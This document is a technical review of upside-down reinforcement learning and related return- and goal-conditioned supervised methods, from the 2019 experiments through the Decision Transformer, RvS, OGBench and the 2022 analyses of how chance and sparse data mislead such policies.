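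On TakeCover, the scores of the two rival methods varied widely between tests, while those of upside-down reinforcement learning were steadier. On the pendulum, the rival methods typically solved the task in fewer than 1 million steps, while some runs of upside-down reinforcement learning had not solved it after 5 million. Other methods had already solved these tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that the rivals were not the strongest algorithms of 2019. The results show that imitating relabeled attempts can work on tasks of moderate difficulty, which was not obvious at the time.

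The researchers then withheld all rewards until the last step of the episode and gave the total there. Most older methods became unstable, learned very slowly or failed. Upside-down reinforcement learning kept most of its performance, and on the pendulum it improved. It should be less sensitive to this change because an episode's total return is the same whether it arrives gradually or at the end. The only difference is that the desired return then stays constant during the episode while the desired horizon counts down.

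The comparison is fairest on LunarLander, where the researchers retuned every method after delaying the rewards. A2C could still solve this task, but only with a few of the settings they tried. On the other tasks, every method kept the settings chosen for immediate rewards, so the older methods might have done better if retuned.

### Networks that ignored the command

In early experiments, Srivastava and colleagues joined the command to the observation and fed both to an ordinary network, which sometimes worked, but the results varied greatly between runs. They argue that such a network can give the command almost no weight and still predict the recorded actions fairly well, especially early on, when the experience is not very diverse. A random agent fires its engines at random whatever its return, so at first the command carries little information about the action. But a network that learns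 to ignore the command can't respond to a higher one later.

The remedy was Schmidhuber's old idea of fast weights, in which one part of a network sets the weights of another. In the simpler version, the network multiplies each feature of the observation by a number between 0 and 1 computed from the command. In the other, the command determines all the weights applied to the observation. The first layer of an ordinary network only adds the command's contribution to the observation's, and training can shrink the command's contribution to almost nothing. Multiplication makes the command's influence harder to remove, and it made training considerably more reliable. The method therefore needed both the supervised objective and a network structure that makes the action depend strongly on the command.

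*Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) goes much further by feeding the command to a generator network that outputs all the weights of a separate policy network. An evaluator network estimates the return of each generated policy. *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators* (Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues, 2025) removes the evaluator and relies on relabeling. It generates a policy for a commanded return, adds random noise to the policy's weights, runs the policy, and stores the noisy weights with the return obtained. Training then moves the generator's output for that return toward the stored weights.

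In 20 runs per task, this method reached the maximum return of 1,000 on a pendulum task, though more slowly than competing methods. On Swimmer it scored 300, compared with 320 for the version with an evaluator, and on a hopping robot it matched that version at about 2,070. Its final returns varied more between runs. The trained generator could produce policies for returns across the whole range, including returns not seen in training.

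Two policies can earn the same return with very different weights. Training then pulls the generator's output toward their average, which may be useless. Schmidhuber gives a simpler example of this problem: a robot that has passed an obstacle equally often on the left and on the right may learn to steer down the middle. Di Ventura and colleagues rarely saw the problem. They suggest that the first policies in the store lead the generator to one arrangement of weights, and that later policies are variations on it.

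The behavior function doesn't have to be a neural network. In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control*, Cardenas-Cartagena, Falzari and colleagues (2024) tried several other kinds of model, mainly combinations of many decision trees, to get policies that people can inspect more easily. They scored how much each input mattered and found that in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a random forest relied most on how fast the pole was tipping. These scores don't explain a decision step by step, and the researchers concede that a forest is harder to read than a single tree.

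On CartPole, the neural network and XGBoost both scored almost exactly the 200 points commanded, and the random forest scored 188. XGBoost builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. On Lunar Lander, all the models scored far less than commanded.

| Behavior function | Commanded return | Average return obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 49 | −157 |
| Random forest | 57 | −55 |
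| XGBoost | 136 | −77 |
| Nearest neighbors | 62 | −128 |

They trained for only 500 episodes, far less than in the 2019 experiments, where the agents averaged more than 200. The neural network was also ordinary, apparently without fast weights, which may partly explain why it came last.

### How closely agents obeyed

The store keeps only the best episodes, so a trained agent might do its best whatever the command. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on LunarLander by giving one trained agent a range of desired returns and averaging the returns it obtained over 100 episodes for each. The correlation between commanded and obtained returns was about 0.98. The agent could still land badly when given a low target, although the later stages of its training used episodes with returns close to the maximum.

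The correlation shows that the obtained returns rose in line with the commands, but not that they matched them. An agent that always earned half of what it was told to earn would have a correlation of 1. Other agents followed their commands less closely. One agent, trained on the delayed-reward version of LunarLander, earned over 200 for most commands and did worse only when the command was very low. Another agent, trained the same way but with a different random seed, followed its commands closely. On TakeCover, where monsters shoot at random, higher commands made the returns more variable without raising the average much.

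The likely cause is forgetting. Schmidhuber had warned that discarding the less rewarding attempts could make the controller forget how to obey commands for low rewards. Ashley and colleagues saw a similar effect while testing another of his ideas, commands that also specify whether the return should be less than, equal to or more than a given value. Such commands are closer to what people usually want, since few users care about earning exactly 135 points. Ashley's team made the training examples by pairing recorded episodes at random and comparing their returns.

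Their first test had six levers: lever 1 gave 1 point, lever 2 gave 2, and so on. The agent followed commands for an exact return. For "more than 2", levers 3 to 6 are all correct, but the agent strongly preferred lever 6. For "less than 5", it preferred lever 4, the best of the allowed ones. The researchers had not expected this preference for high returns. They suspect it arose because the store held only 100 episodes and filled up with high-return episodes as the commanded returns rose.

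On CartPole, where the store had no size limit, the agent did nearly the opposite. When commanded to get more than a given return, it got only slightly more, and when commanded to get less, it got far less. Both behaviors obey the command, so when several actions are correct, the stored data determine which one the agent chooses. Di Ventura and colleagues later dealt with the imbalance in the stored data by grouping policies by return and choosing how often to sample from each group, which they found crucial for stable training.

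The problem persists in newer models. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, argue that models conditioned on a return often process it as an ordinary numerical input, with no guarantee that a higher command leads to a higher return. They train a Q-value function alongside the policy and push the policy toward actions whose Q-value agrees with the command. They report better control and higher returns on standard benchmarks, but their approach brings back the value estimates that the 2019 method was meant to avoid.

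### Returns that came from luck

Srivastava and colleagues test an agent by commanding a return that earlier episodes achieved, assuming the agent can achieve it again. They note that this assumption is reasonable in many practical environments but not in arbitrarily stochastic ones. A relabeled episode shows that a return was possible, but not that the episode's actions were a good way to achieve it.

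Suppose one action earns 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 6. In the training data, every 10 comes from the first action, so an agent commanded to earn 10 will choose it and average 5. The training loop makes this worse because its replay buffer favors the episodes that earned 10, and its commands rise to match them. Srivastava and colleagues saw no sign that randomness limited their agents' performance. They suggested that when randomness is limited, an agent can recover from an unexpected result by reacting to the new state and the updated command. They left the theory for stochastic environments as an open problem, and *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) later reached a negative result.

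Schmidhuber had already proposed fixing this by commanding expected returns instead of actual ones. The agent averages the rewards it has received for each action in each state. When it relabels an attempt, it adds up these averages instead of the actual rewards. The gamble then gets the label 5 and the safe action the label 6, so the highest return in the records is 6, and an agent given this command takes the safe action.

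This works if luck affects only the rewards. If luck also affects which state comes next, an action can still look good because it happened to lead to a good state. Schmidhuber proposes using dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it, and acknowledges that this adopts central parts of traditional reinforcement learning. The 2019 experiments did not use dynamic programming, so they don't show whether the method would stay as simple with it.

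Schmidhuber also suggests treating luck as hidden information. A network that receives the current time as an input, or remembers its whole history, could learn that a gamble paid off on one occasion without treating it as a reliable choice. But this helps the agent choose next time only if the payoffs follow a pattern the network can discover.

### One agent for several kinds of data

A command can be any property of a past attempt that a program can check. Schmidhuber's examples include reaching a particular state, or visiting it at least three times but no more than five. In another example, a person is filmed imitating a robot's movements. The robot learns to produce those movements when given the video, and the person can later film a new movement for it to copy. Schmidhuber described this form of relabeling, in which a human demonstration serves as the command, but did not test it.

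Arulkumaran, Ashley and colleagues (2022), in *All You Need Is Supervised Learning*, used this flexibility to train one design of agent, with the same settings throughout, on five versions of CartPole:

- In the ordinary version, the agent gathered its own data.
- For imitation, it learned from five perfect episodes without any information about rewards. With the command left out, the method is plain behavioral cloning.
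- For offline learning, it got a fixed set of the 1,000 worst episodes from an earlier agent, with an average return of 162 out of 500.
- In the goal version, the command also included a position for the cart.
- In the last version, the physical properties of the cart and pole changed between episodes, so the agent had to adapt to each new combination.

The agent learned in all five. The researchers say the agent may not match specialized algorithms, and CartPole is one of the easiest tests in the field, so the result is evidence of breadth more than of strength. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the agent a description of the reward function instead of a desired return, and relabels the same experience with the rewards that other reward functions would have given.

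By 2022 the offline version looked the most promising. Ashley and colleagues wrote that methods of this family had done remarkably well on fixed datasets but still struggled to compete when agents had to gather their own data. They suspected that forgetting was part of the reason, since an agent that learns from a fixed dataset doesn't replace its earlier experience with new data.

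## 2019 to 2021: goals, rewards and recorded data as commands

In December 2019, the same month as the first two papers on upside-down reinforcement learning, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published two closely related methods. Ghosh and colleagues used goals as commands, while Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, used returns. By the end of 2021, other researchers were training agents on fixed datasets with the same supervised objective, so the agents learned without making any attempts of their own.

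### Goal-conditioned supervised learning

The algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues, goal-conditioned supervised learning, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a goal and run the current policy with that goal as its command.
2. Relabel the attempt, using every later state as a command for every earlier one.
3. Add the relabeled examples to a dataset that also holds those from all earlier rounds.
4. Train the policy to predict the recorded actions in the whole dataset.

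Unlike upside-down reinforcement learning, which keeps only the best episodes, the method learns from every attempt.

Ghosh and colleagues proved that the supervised objective bounds the agent's real performance from below. For simplicity, the proof assumes that one old policy collected all the data and that relabeling uses only the final state of each attempt. The theorem is

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C.

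- J(π) is the probability that policy π is at the commanded goal when time runs out, averaged over the goals it may have to reach.
- J_GCSL(π) is the supervised objective. For each attempt by the old policy, it adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that π gives to the recorded actions when its command is the state where the attempt ended, and then averages over attempts.
- T is the number of steps in an attempt.
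- α is the largest difference between the new and old policies' action probabilities (the total variation distance) in any state, for any goal and any time remaining.
- C is a constant that doesn't depend on π.

The proof starts from the lower bound behind TRPO, which estimates a new policy's performance from the old policy's attempts and subtracts a penalty for the difference between the two policies. In a goal-reaching task, that estimate counts only attempts that reached their commanded goal. The supervised objective also includes the failures, relabeled. The added terms are logarithms of probabilities, which are never above zero, so they can only lower the total, and it remains a lower bound. The gap is small if the old policy rarely failed, or if its failures were similar to its successes.

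Raising a lower bound doesn't necessarily raise the quantity it bounds. Suppose the robot on the strip of five squares always pushes left, whatever its command. Every attempt ends on square 1, and every relabeled example is labeled with a push to the left. The policy already predicts these labels perfectly, so J_GCSL is at its maximum of 0 and training changes nothing, yet the robot never reaches square 5. The theorem still holds because C is low enough to keep the bound below the true objective. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the old policy needs some chance of reaching the goals, as in comparable guarantees for Q-learning.

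The penalty is also large. Attempts in their experiments lasted 50 steps, which makes 4T(T − 1) equal to 9,800. If the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old one's by one percentage point in a single state, the penalty is 0.98, while J can't exceed 1. Because C depends on the old policy, the bound changes each round, so the theorem doesn't show that each round improves on the last. Later researchers constructed cases in which the repeated procedure fails to converge.

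Their other theorem is more informative but covers only deterministic environments. Suppose the old policy gives every action some chance, and the trained policy's action probabilities are within ε of a perfect imitator's in every state and for every command. Then, over T steps, the trained policy's probability of success is less than εT below the best possible. The two policies choose differently at each step with probability at most ε, so they choose differently at least once with probability at most εT. As long as they choose the same actions, a deterministic environment gives them the same results. With 50 steps and an ε of 0.002, the shortfall is below 10 percentage points. This accuracy is hard to achieve in every state, because a network usually fits well only where it has plenty of data.

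### Five tasks without a value function

Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks: moving through four connected rooms, pushing a block with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft, opening a cabinet door and turning a valve with a three-fingered claw. They compared it with PPO and with TD3, an improved version of DDPG, which they combined with hindsight experience replay. Over five training runs per task, the supervised method came much closer to the goals than either on pushing and on the valve, and slightly closer on the lander. PPO was slightly better on the door, where exploration matters less. PPO was at a disadvantage because it can't use relabeled data and received a reward only when it came within a set distance of the goal.

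The supervised method was also less sensitive to its settings than TD3, which needs a value function and slowly changing copies of both its networks. Its results varied less across nine combinations of network size and training frequency. Given 200 expert demonstrations of the pushing task, the supervised method kept improving, while TD3 barely improved on the policy it had copied from the expert.

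The theory includes the number of steps remaining in the command, but the main version of the method left it out. Despite the problem of slow routes, the trained agents mostly took fairly direct paths. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that sharing one network across all time limits pushes the policy toward consistent behavior. Adding the number of steps sped up learning on the lander but harmed it on the pushing task, where it made exploration less effective. Learning was much slower when all the data came from a random policy instead of the policy being trained.

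### Returns and advantages as commands

Kumar and colleagues tried two kinds of command. The simpler is the return from the current step onward, as in upside-down reinforcement learning, but with later rewards discounted and no time limit. The other is the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the policy usually does from that state. If the policy typically earns 50 points from some state, and one attempt earned 60 after taking an action there, that action is labeled +10. An attempt that starts in a bad position can therefore still supply examples of good actions.

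The advantage version needs a value function to estimate the typical return, and Kumar and colleagues trained theirs with a form of bootstrapping. This gives up some of what made these methods attractive. But the value function only helps compute the labels, and the policy still learns by predicting recorded actions.

They also justified raising the commands over time by looking for the policy with the highest expected return that stays close to the recorded data. In the solution, the probability of each return Z is proportional to its frequency in the data multiplied by exp(Z/β), where β sets how closely the policy must stick to the data. If β is 10, a return of 120 gains about 7.4 times as much weight as a return of 100. Attempts with the same return keep their original proportions, so the learner can imitate without weighting, and only the commands have to rise. The derivation treats the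 environment's responses as independent of the return, which is wrong when luck affects the result.

In practice, they drew the commands from a bell curve whose center followed the highest values in the recent data. They removed the oldest data from storage, whereas Srivastava and colleagues removed the worst. Both groups got better results when they multiplied the command into the network.

The advantage version did substantially better than the return version on all four standard tasks. It beat TRPO and was comparable to or better than PPO, but trailed the best methods of the time. On LunarLander it scored 238, which Kumar and colleagues compare with about 150 for upside-down reinforcement learning. Srivastava and colleagues' agents averaged more than 200, however, so the real difference was probably smaller. When trained on a fixed set of a million steps from a half-trained policy, the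 advantage version outperformed the policy that produced the data. The return version did about as well as behavioral cloning on the same data, which suggests that commanding a high return added little when the agent could not gather new data.

### Human play and the Decision Transformer

Offline learning matters where trial and error is dangerous or expensive. It also reduces these methods to a single round of relabeling and imitation.

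One source of such data is people playing. Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, had people operate a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons. The operators chose and pursued their own goals, such as getting a ball into a cup. Relabeling suits this kind of data because a person playing usually means to bring about the state that follows. But a person can place, toss or bounce the ball into the cup, and a policy given only the goal may blend these actions. According to *PLATO* (2022), the play method deals with this by compressing one or two seconds of play at a time into "plans". The policy receives both the goal and a plan for reaching it.

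*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the return-conditioned version to fixed datasets. It used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. For each step, the sequence lists the return still to come, the state and the action. The model sees the most recent steps, typically 20 to 50, and learns to predict the recorded actions. At test time, it uses the desired return in the same way as upside-down reinforcement learning.

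The main comparison used D4RL, a collection of datasets in which simulated robots walk, run or hop with varying skill. On a scale where 100 corresponds to an expert, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over nine datasets, compared with 63.9 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading value-based method that lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data. On four Atari games, the Decision Transformer clearly beat CQL on Breakout, was close on Pong and Seaquest, and lost badly on Qbert, 15 to 104.

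The Decision Transformer did especially well when the reward came late. In one task, the agent had to pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty room and open a door in the third, with a reward only at the door. Trained on 10,000 random episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. Bootstrapping has to pass the value of opening the door back through the empty room one step at a time, whereas a relabeled episode links picking up the key directly to success. When Chen and colleagues withheld all rewards until the end of the hopping task, CQL's score on one dataset fell from 48.6 to 2.0, while the Decision Transformer's fell from 82.7 to 78.5.

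However, they also found that a much simpler method, cloning only the best attempts without any command, could do about as well. On the key-and-door task, cloning the successful episodes gave a success rate of 95.1%. On the walking and hopping tasks, cloning the best 10% of the data roughly matched the Decision Transformer. Conditioning on a high return may therefore do little more than select good data. The transformer did better on Atari, where data were scarce and discarding most of them hurt performance. On Breakout, it scored 267.5, against 28.5 for cloning the best 10%. Having past steps as input also helped there, and its score dropped to 73.9 when it was given only the current step.

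### Simple networks and the choice of command

Kumar and colleagues had needed advantages to get good results from fixed data, and Chen and colleagues had used a transformer. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, found that neither was necessary on most of their tasks. Their network had two layers of 1,024 units and took the state and command joined as one input, which Srivastava and colleagues had found unreliable. Emmons and colleagues argue that earlier networks were probably too small, since a policy that obeys many commands must represent many behaviors. Some tasks also needed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent memorization.

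The table shows averages over the nine D4RL datasets that Chen and colleagues used, calculated from the scores in *RvS*.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning on all the data | 51.9 |
| Two-layer network with a reward command | 71.7 |
| Cloning the best 10% of attempts | 74.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 |
| CQL | 80.6 |

The CQL result reverses the ranking from the Decision Transformer paper. Chen and colleagues had copied CQL's scores from its original publication, which used an older version of the datasets. When Emmons and colleagues reran CQL on the corrected version, its average rose from 63.9 to 80.6. The return-conditioned methods still scored far higher than plain cloning, but lower than CQL. They were also weak on datasets of random behavior, where the Decision Transformer averaged 3.9 and CQL 10.1.

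The choice of command mattered more than the choice of network. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a target, the same two-layer network averaged 53.5 when the command was a location and 25.6 when it was a reward. The Decision Transformer, which is also given a reward as its command, averaged 19.8. In a simulated kitchen with several jobs to do, the scores were 54.0 for goals and 1.0 for rewards, although cloning with no command reached 51.5. In the maze, a reward only distinguishes attempts that reached one target from those that didn't, while a location command lets the network learn from every attempt, wherever it ended. Emmons and colleagues suspect that spatial goals also help the network generalize to nearby places. The comparison slightly favors goals, because the person giving the command has to know which location earns the reward.

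They also found that reward commands could control an agent poorly. They trained one agent on a mixture of mediocre and expert walking. A command of 100 produced a return of about 70, while a command of 110 produced about 105. The agent could reproduce either kind of walking in its data but nothing in between. It followed commands much less closely than the agent in the 2019 LunarLander experiment. The researchers had to find a good command for each task by trying commands in the environment, which is impossible with only recorded data.

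Emmons and colleagues also tested the goal version on the five tasks of Ghosh and colleagues, using only random data. It reached the goal in 62.0% of attempts on average, against 58.0% for the original method, which kept collecting new data. This weakens the earlier evidence that repeated collection is essential. But results varied widely by task. The version trained on random data did better on the door task, with 95.8% against 28.0%, and worse in the four rooms, with 63.0% against 81.0%.

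### Where cloning stands on OGBench

In 2021, goal commands looked competitive with value-based methods. They averaged 53.5 on AntMaze, slightly higher than CQL's 50.6 on an older version of the data. Value-based methods then improved much faster. In *OGBench*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) reran newer methods on one of the large AntMaze datasets. Goal-conditioned cloning scored 41%, close to the 37% that Emmons and colleagues had reported. The best value-based method scored 87%, compared with CQL's earlier published score of 15%.

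OGBench is a benchmark of 85 datasets for agents that must learn to reach goals from recorded data without rewards. It compares goal-conditioned cloning with five methods that learn values. Park and colleagues tuned all six methods about equally and ran each eight times, or four times when the agent saw only images. The table gives success rates for some of the tasks.

| Task | Goal-conditioned cloning | Best value-based method |
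|---|---|---|
| Ant robot, large maze, long recorded walks | 24% | 91% |
| Ant robot, large maze, short recorded walks | 3% | 67% |
| Ant robot, maze with random teleporters | 26% | 53% |
| Robot arm, moving one cube | 6% | 68% |
| Robot arm, puzzle with nine buttons | 2% | 95% |
| Ant robot dribbling a ball, short recordings | 24% | 21% |

The last row shows one of the few cases where cloning scored highest, and its lead is within the noise. On the hardest tasks, such as arranging four cubes, every method scored close to zero.

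In the maze with short recordings, no recorded walk covers more than four cells, so the agent has to combine pieces of different walks. If one walk goes from A to B and another from B to C, relabeling never produces an example that starts at A and has C as its command. Bootstrapping can pass the value of reaching C back to B and from there to A. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) likewise notes that cloning can't explicitly extend what is reachable beyond the recorded behavior. Methods that rely on a value of the recorded behavior, without bootstrapping, have the same problem. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which estimates values by learning to distinguish states reached in a recorded attempt from random states, scored 83% with long walks but only 11% with short ones.

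That 83% is much better than the 24% for cloning on the same long walks, so combining pieces can't be the whole explanation. Even a value function for the recorded behavior helps the learner choose among recorded actions, whereas cloning copies them all. The best method in both mazes, hierarchical implicit Q-learning, learns one value function and uses it to train two policies, one that proposes a nearby subgoal and another that walks to it.

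Subgoals help partly because relabeling gives better examples for nearby goals than for distant ones. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, point out that the recorded action is much more likely to be good when the goal is a state a few steps later. Over a long stretch, the recorded attempt has more chances to take detours, so the problem of slow routes returns.

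Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, found that training on distant goals also makes a policy worse at reaching nearby ones. They trained policies on relabeled goals at various distances, then tested them all on the same kind of nearby subgoals, chosen by a planner with perfect knowledge. Cloned policies did much worse when their training goals had been far away. Policies that also learned from values declined less, though how much less depended on the method.

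Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that distant goals tend to narrow down the right action less than near ones. A robot arm that has to put three objects in their places can do so in six orders. A picture of the finished arrangement doesn't show which object to move first, but a picture of the scene a few seconds from now does. They measure how much a goal narrows down the action with the mutual information between the two, which is how much knowing the goal reduces uncertainty about the action once the state is known. They prove that it never increases as the goal moves further into the future, if the recorded behavior depends only on the current state. They also measured how strongly the trained networks' actions responded to small changes in the goal. Training on distant goals made networks respond less to the goal and more to the state, even when the goal was close. Networks in the 2019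 experiments had ignored their commands for a similar reason.

Ghosh and colleagues found that relabeling only up to three steps ahead made their agents worse. Those agents had to reach distant goals directly, and training on goals at most three steps away left every test command unfamiliar. The 2026 experiments avoided this problem by supplying subgoals, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

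Some of the poor results for cloning may come from the type of network. The usual version predicts a single bell curve over actions, so it does badly when several different actions are good. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) includes a more flexible version, apparently based on flow matching, which can represent several distinct actions. In a large maze where the agent is a moving point, ordinary cloning scored 25%, the flexible version 71% and the best of eleven value-based methods 50%. This is the strongest recent result for cloning, but quasimetric reinforcement learning, which it beat, scored 7%, while Park and colleagues had reported 86% for that method on what appears to be the same task. On another task in the 2026 comparison, the flexible version scored 13% and contrastive reinforcement learning 87%.

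Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the problems caused by distant goals by first training a policy only on nearby goals. They then trained the full policy to match both the first policy's actions and how those actions changed with the input. This improved results across 16 tasks, most of all when the robot had to handle several objects. The technique builds on methods such as Zhou and Kao's, which uses value estimates to decide which subgoals to learn from, so the improvement did not come from imitation alone.

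## 2022: how chance and thin data mislead outcome-conditioned policies

Most of the 2021 evidence for return-conditioned policies came from simulated robots and Atari games, where the same action nearly always has the same result. In 2022, several groups independently studied what these policies learn when chance matters more, or when the data rarely contain the commanded outcome. A single round of training on a fixed dataset is enough to show where imitation goes wrong, though repeated rounds add other difficulties.

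### What imitation learns from unlimited data

Suppose the dataset is unlimited and the network fits it perfectly. The network then matches the behavior function of upside-down reinforcement learning, which gives each action its share among the attempts that achieved the command. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, rewrite this share with Bayes' rule. The chance that an agent in state s takes action a and then achieves outcome c is

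P(a | s) × P(c | s, a).

Dividing by the overall chance of the outcome gives the share of action a among the attempts that achieved it:

P(a | s, c) = P(a | s) × P(c | s, a) / P(c | s).

The left side is the learned policy, and P(a | s) is the behavior policy. Training therefore multiplies the behavior policy's probability for each action by the chance that the commanded outcome followed that action. The denominator, which is the same for every action, only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

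For example, a delivery company might train a policy on 100 recorded trips and then command it to arrive on time.

| Road | Trips | Arrived on time |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 90 | 18 |
| Back road | 10 | 8 |

Of the 26 punctual trips, 18 used the highway, so the learned policy takes the highway 69% of the time. It arrives on time in 38% of its trips, compared with 26% for the drivers and 80% for always taking the back road. Most of the punctual trips used the highway because drivers mostly take the highway. Comparing them with the late trips would show which road is better, but training under this command doesn't use the late trips.

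When the outcome is success or failure, P(c | s, a) is the Q-value of the action under the behavior policy. So the policy contains value information, but the drivers' habits weaken its influence. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) works out the relation between outcome-conditioned policies and Q-values. It shows that imitating relabeled experience doesn't necessarily improve the policy, and that a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

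Commanding a return can do more damage. A Q-value averages over all the returns that can follow an action, whereas Bayes' rule weights the action by its chance of producing one particular return. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action earns 100 points with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 10. A policy commanded to earn 100 always picks the first action and averages 1 point. It can do worse than the agents it learned from, and more data would not help.

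### How far the policy can fall short

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy is still close to the best possible one under three conditions:

- **Return coverage:** From every starting state, the behavior policy earns exactly the commanded return with a probability of at least α.
- **Near-determinism:** Each action in each state has one normal reward and one normal next state, and the probability that anything else happens is at most ε. The starting state can be random.
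- **Consistent commands:** After every step, the command falls by the reward just received, as in upside-down reinforcement learning.

With unlimited data, there is then a command for which

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε(1/α + 3)H².

π is the learned policy under that command, π* is the best possible policy, J is the expected return and H is the number of steps in an episode. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. The left side is called the regret. The command is the return the best policy would get if nothing abnormal happened, and the user may not know this value.

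The εH² in the bound is the product of two limits. In an episode of H steps, the probability that something abnormal happens is at most εH, and it can lower the return by at most H, the largest possible return. The factor 1/α comes from the denominator in Bayes' rule. If only 1 record in 100 has the commanded return, lucky accidents that occur in 1 record in 1,000 can make up a tenth of the examples for that command.

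The bound grows quickly as the commanded return becomes rarer in the data. Suppose episodes last 50 steps and something abnormal happens once in 10,000 steps. If a tenth of the recorded episodes achieved the commanded return, the regret is at most 3.25 out of a possible 50. If only one in 100 did, the bound rises to about 26. In a deterministic environment ε is 0, so the regret is 0 as long as the best return has some chance of occurring in the data and the user commands it.

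This is a worst-case limit, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct single-decision problems in which the policy falls this far short of its command, up to a constant factor. In one of them, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.99, a gamble gives 1 with a probability of 1% and 0 otherwise, and the data contain each action equally often. A policy commanded to get a reward of 1 always gambles and averages 0.01. Commanding 0.99 instead makes it choose the safe action, so a user might find the right command by trial and error.

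In another of their problems, no command works. A good action pays 1 in 99% of cases and a bad action pays 1 in 1% of cases, but the behavior policy chose the good action only 1% of the time. On average, 10,000 records would look like this:

| Action | Records | Paid 1 | Paid 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Bad | 9,900 | 99 | 9,801 |

When the command is 1, the data contain 99 matching records for each action, so the policy picks between them at random and earns 0.5 on average. When the command is 0, the only other return in the data, it almost always chooses the bad action. The policy loses about half of the achievable reward even though both actions are almost deterministic. A learner that averages the returns in each row of the table would correctly value the good action at 0.99 and the bad one at 0.01.

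Yang and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem, in which the good action failed between 10% and 50% of the time. They trained on 1,000 records. In every case, the return-conditioned policy and a policy that cloned only the successful records both favored neither action.

### When good attempts are rare

Imitation can also fail in a deterministic environment. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the agent first chooses between two branches. On the good branch, the right action earns 1 point per step, but the behavior policy takes it only one time in ten. On the bad branch, the right action earns half a point, and the behavior policy takes it half the time. After a wrong action, the agent earns nothing more.

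To earn k points on the good branch, the behavior policy has to take the right action k times in a row, which has a probability proportional to 0.1ᵏ. On the bad branch it needs 2k right actions, but the probability is proportional to 0.5²ᵏ, or 0.25ᵏ. For a command of 3 points, records from the bad branch outnumber those from the good branch by about 16 to 1, and for 5 points by about 98 to 1. Commanding more points therefore makes the policy more likely to choose the wrong branch, up to H/2 points, the most the bad branch can give. A recorded episode earns more than that with probability at most 10^(−H/2), so the dataset needs about 10^(H/2) episodes before it is likely to contain one, or 10 billion when episodes have 20 steps.

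A value learner can learn from records of individual steps, including the right action on the good branch, without seeing a complete good episode. Such records are common, and bootstrapping adds up the points across them.

For limited data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the gap between the trained policy and the one that unlimited data would produce by

(C/α) H² √(2L).

L measures how far the network's predictions are from the true action probabilities, averaged over the data. C is the largest factor by which the commanded policy visits any state more often than the behavior policy did. Low coverage therefore magnifies ordinary training errors as well as the effects of luck. For a simple class of policies, they also show that this limit shrinks with the fourth root of the number of records, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. They don't know whether this rate is the best possible.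 Comparable guarantees for value-based methods require the data to cover the states and actions of the best policy, but not its returns. However, those guarantees rely on other assumptions about the value network that are harder to interpret.

Cloning only the best attempts has nearly the same guarantees as return conditioning. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the two often score about the same. In theory, return conditioning has an advantage when the worse attempts contain useful information about the environment, because it learns from them too.

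To test the effect of coverage, Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving around a plane with a goal region in the center. The data were 100 random walks that drifted toward the top right corner. In the hardest version, the reward was 1 per step in the goal and -1 per step in a ring around it. A walk that reached the goal would usually spend more time in the ring, so positive returns were very rare, and the return-conditioned policies never achieved one. When the reward instead rose gradually toward the goal, these policies did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning, a value-based method. Environments with the same deterministic physics can thus be easy or hard for return-conditioned policies, depending on the reward function.

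Low coverage can hurt value-based methods too. On a task where a simulated hand manipulates a pen, the Decision Transformer beat both value-based methods, one of which was highly unstable, when there were only 25 human demonstrations. The value-based methods recovered with 5,000 expert demonstrations.

### Why overlapping attempts stay separate

Goal-conditioned cloning struggled with OGBench's short maze recordings, where the agent had to combine parts of different walks. Researchers call this stitching, and return-conditioned policies have the same trouble with it. Suppose every record that starts at A passes through B and then turns away from the goal, while other records start at B and reach the goal, earning 1 point. No record from A earned 1 point, so for state A and a command of 1, the numerator and denominator in Bayes' rule are both 0, and the data don't determine what the network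 outputs. With a command of 0, every record from A matches, and the policy copies whatever the agents did there. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point that had to go around a wall. A two-layer network reached the goal when the usual behavior at the start happened to lead to where the records overlapped, but it failed once they added records that went the other way. The Decision Transformer failed both times. It also takes the earlier steps as input, and no record contained the walk from the start followed by a turn toward the goal.

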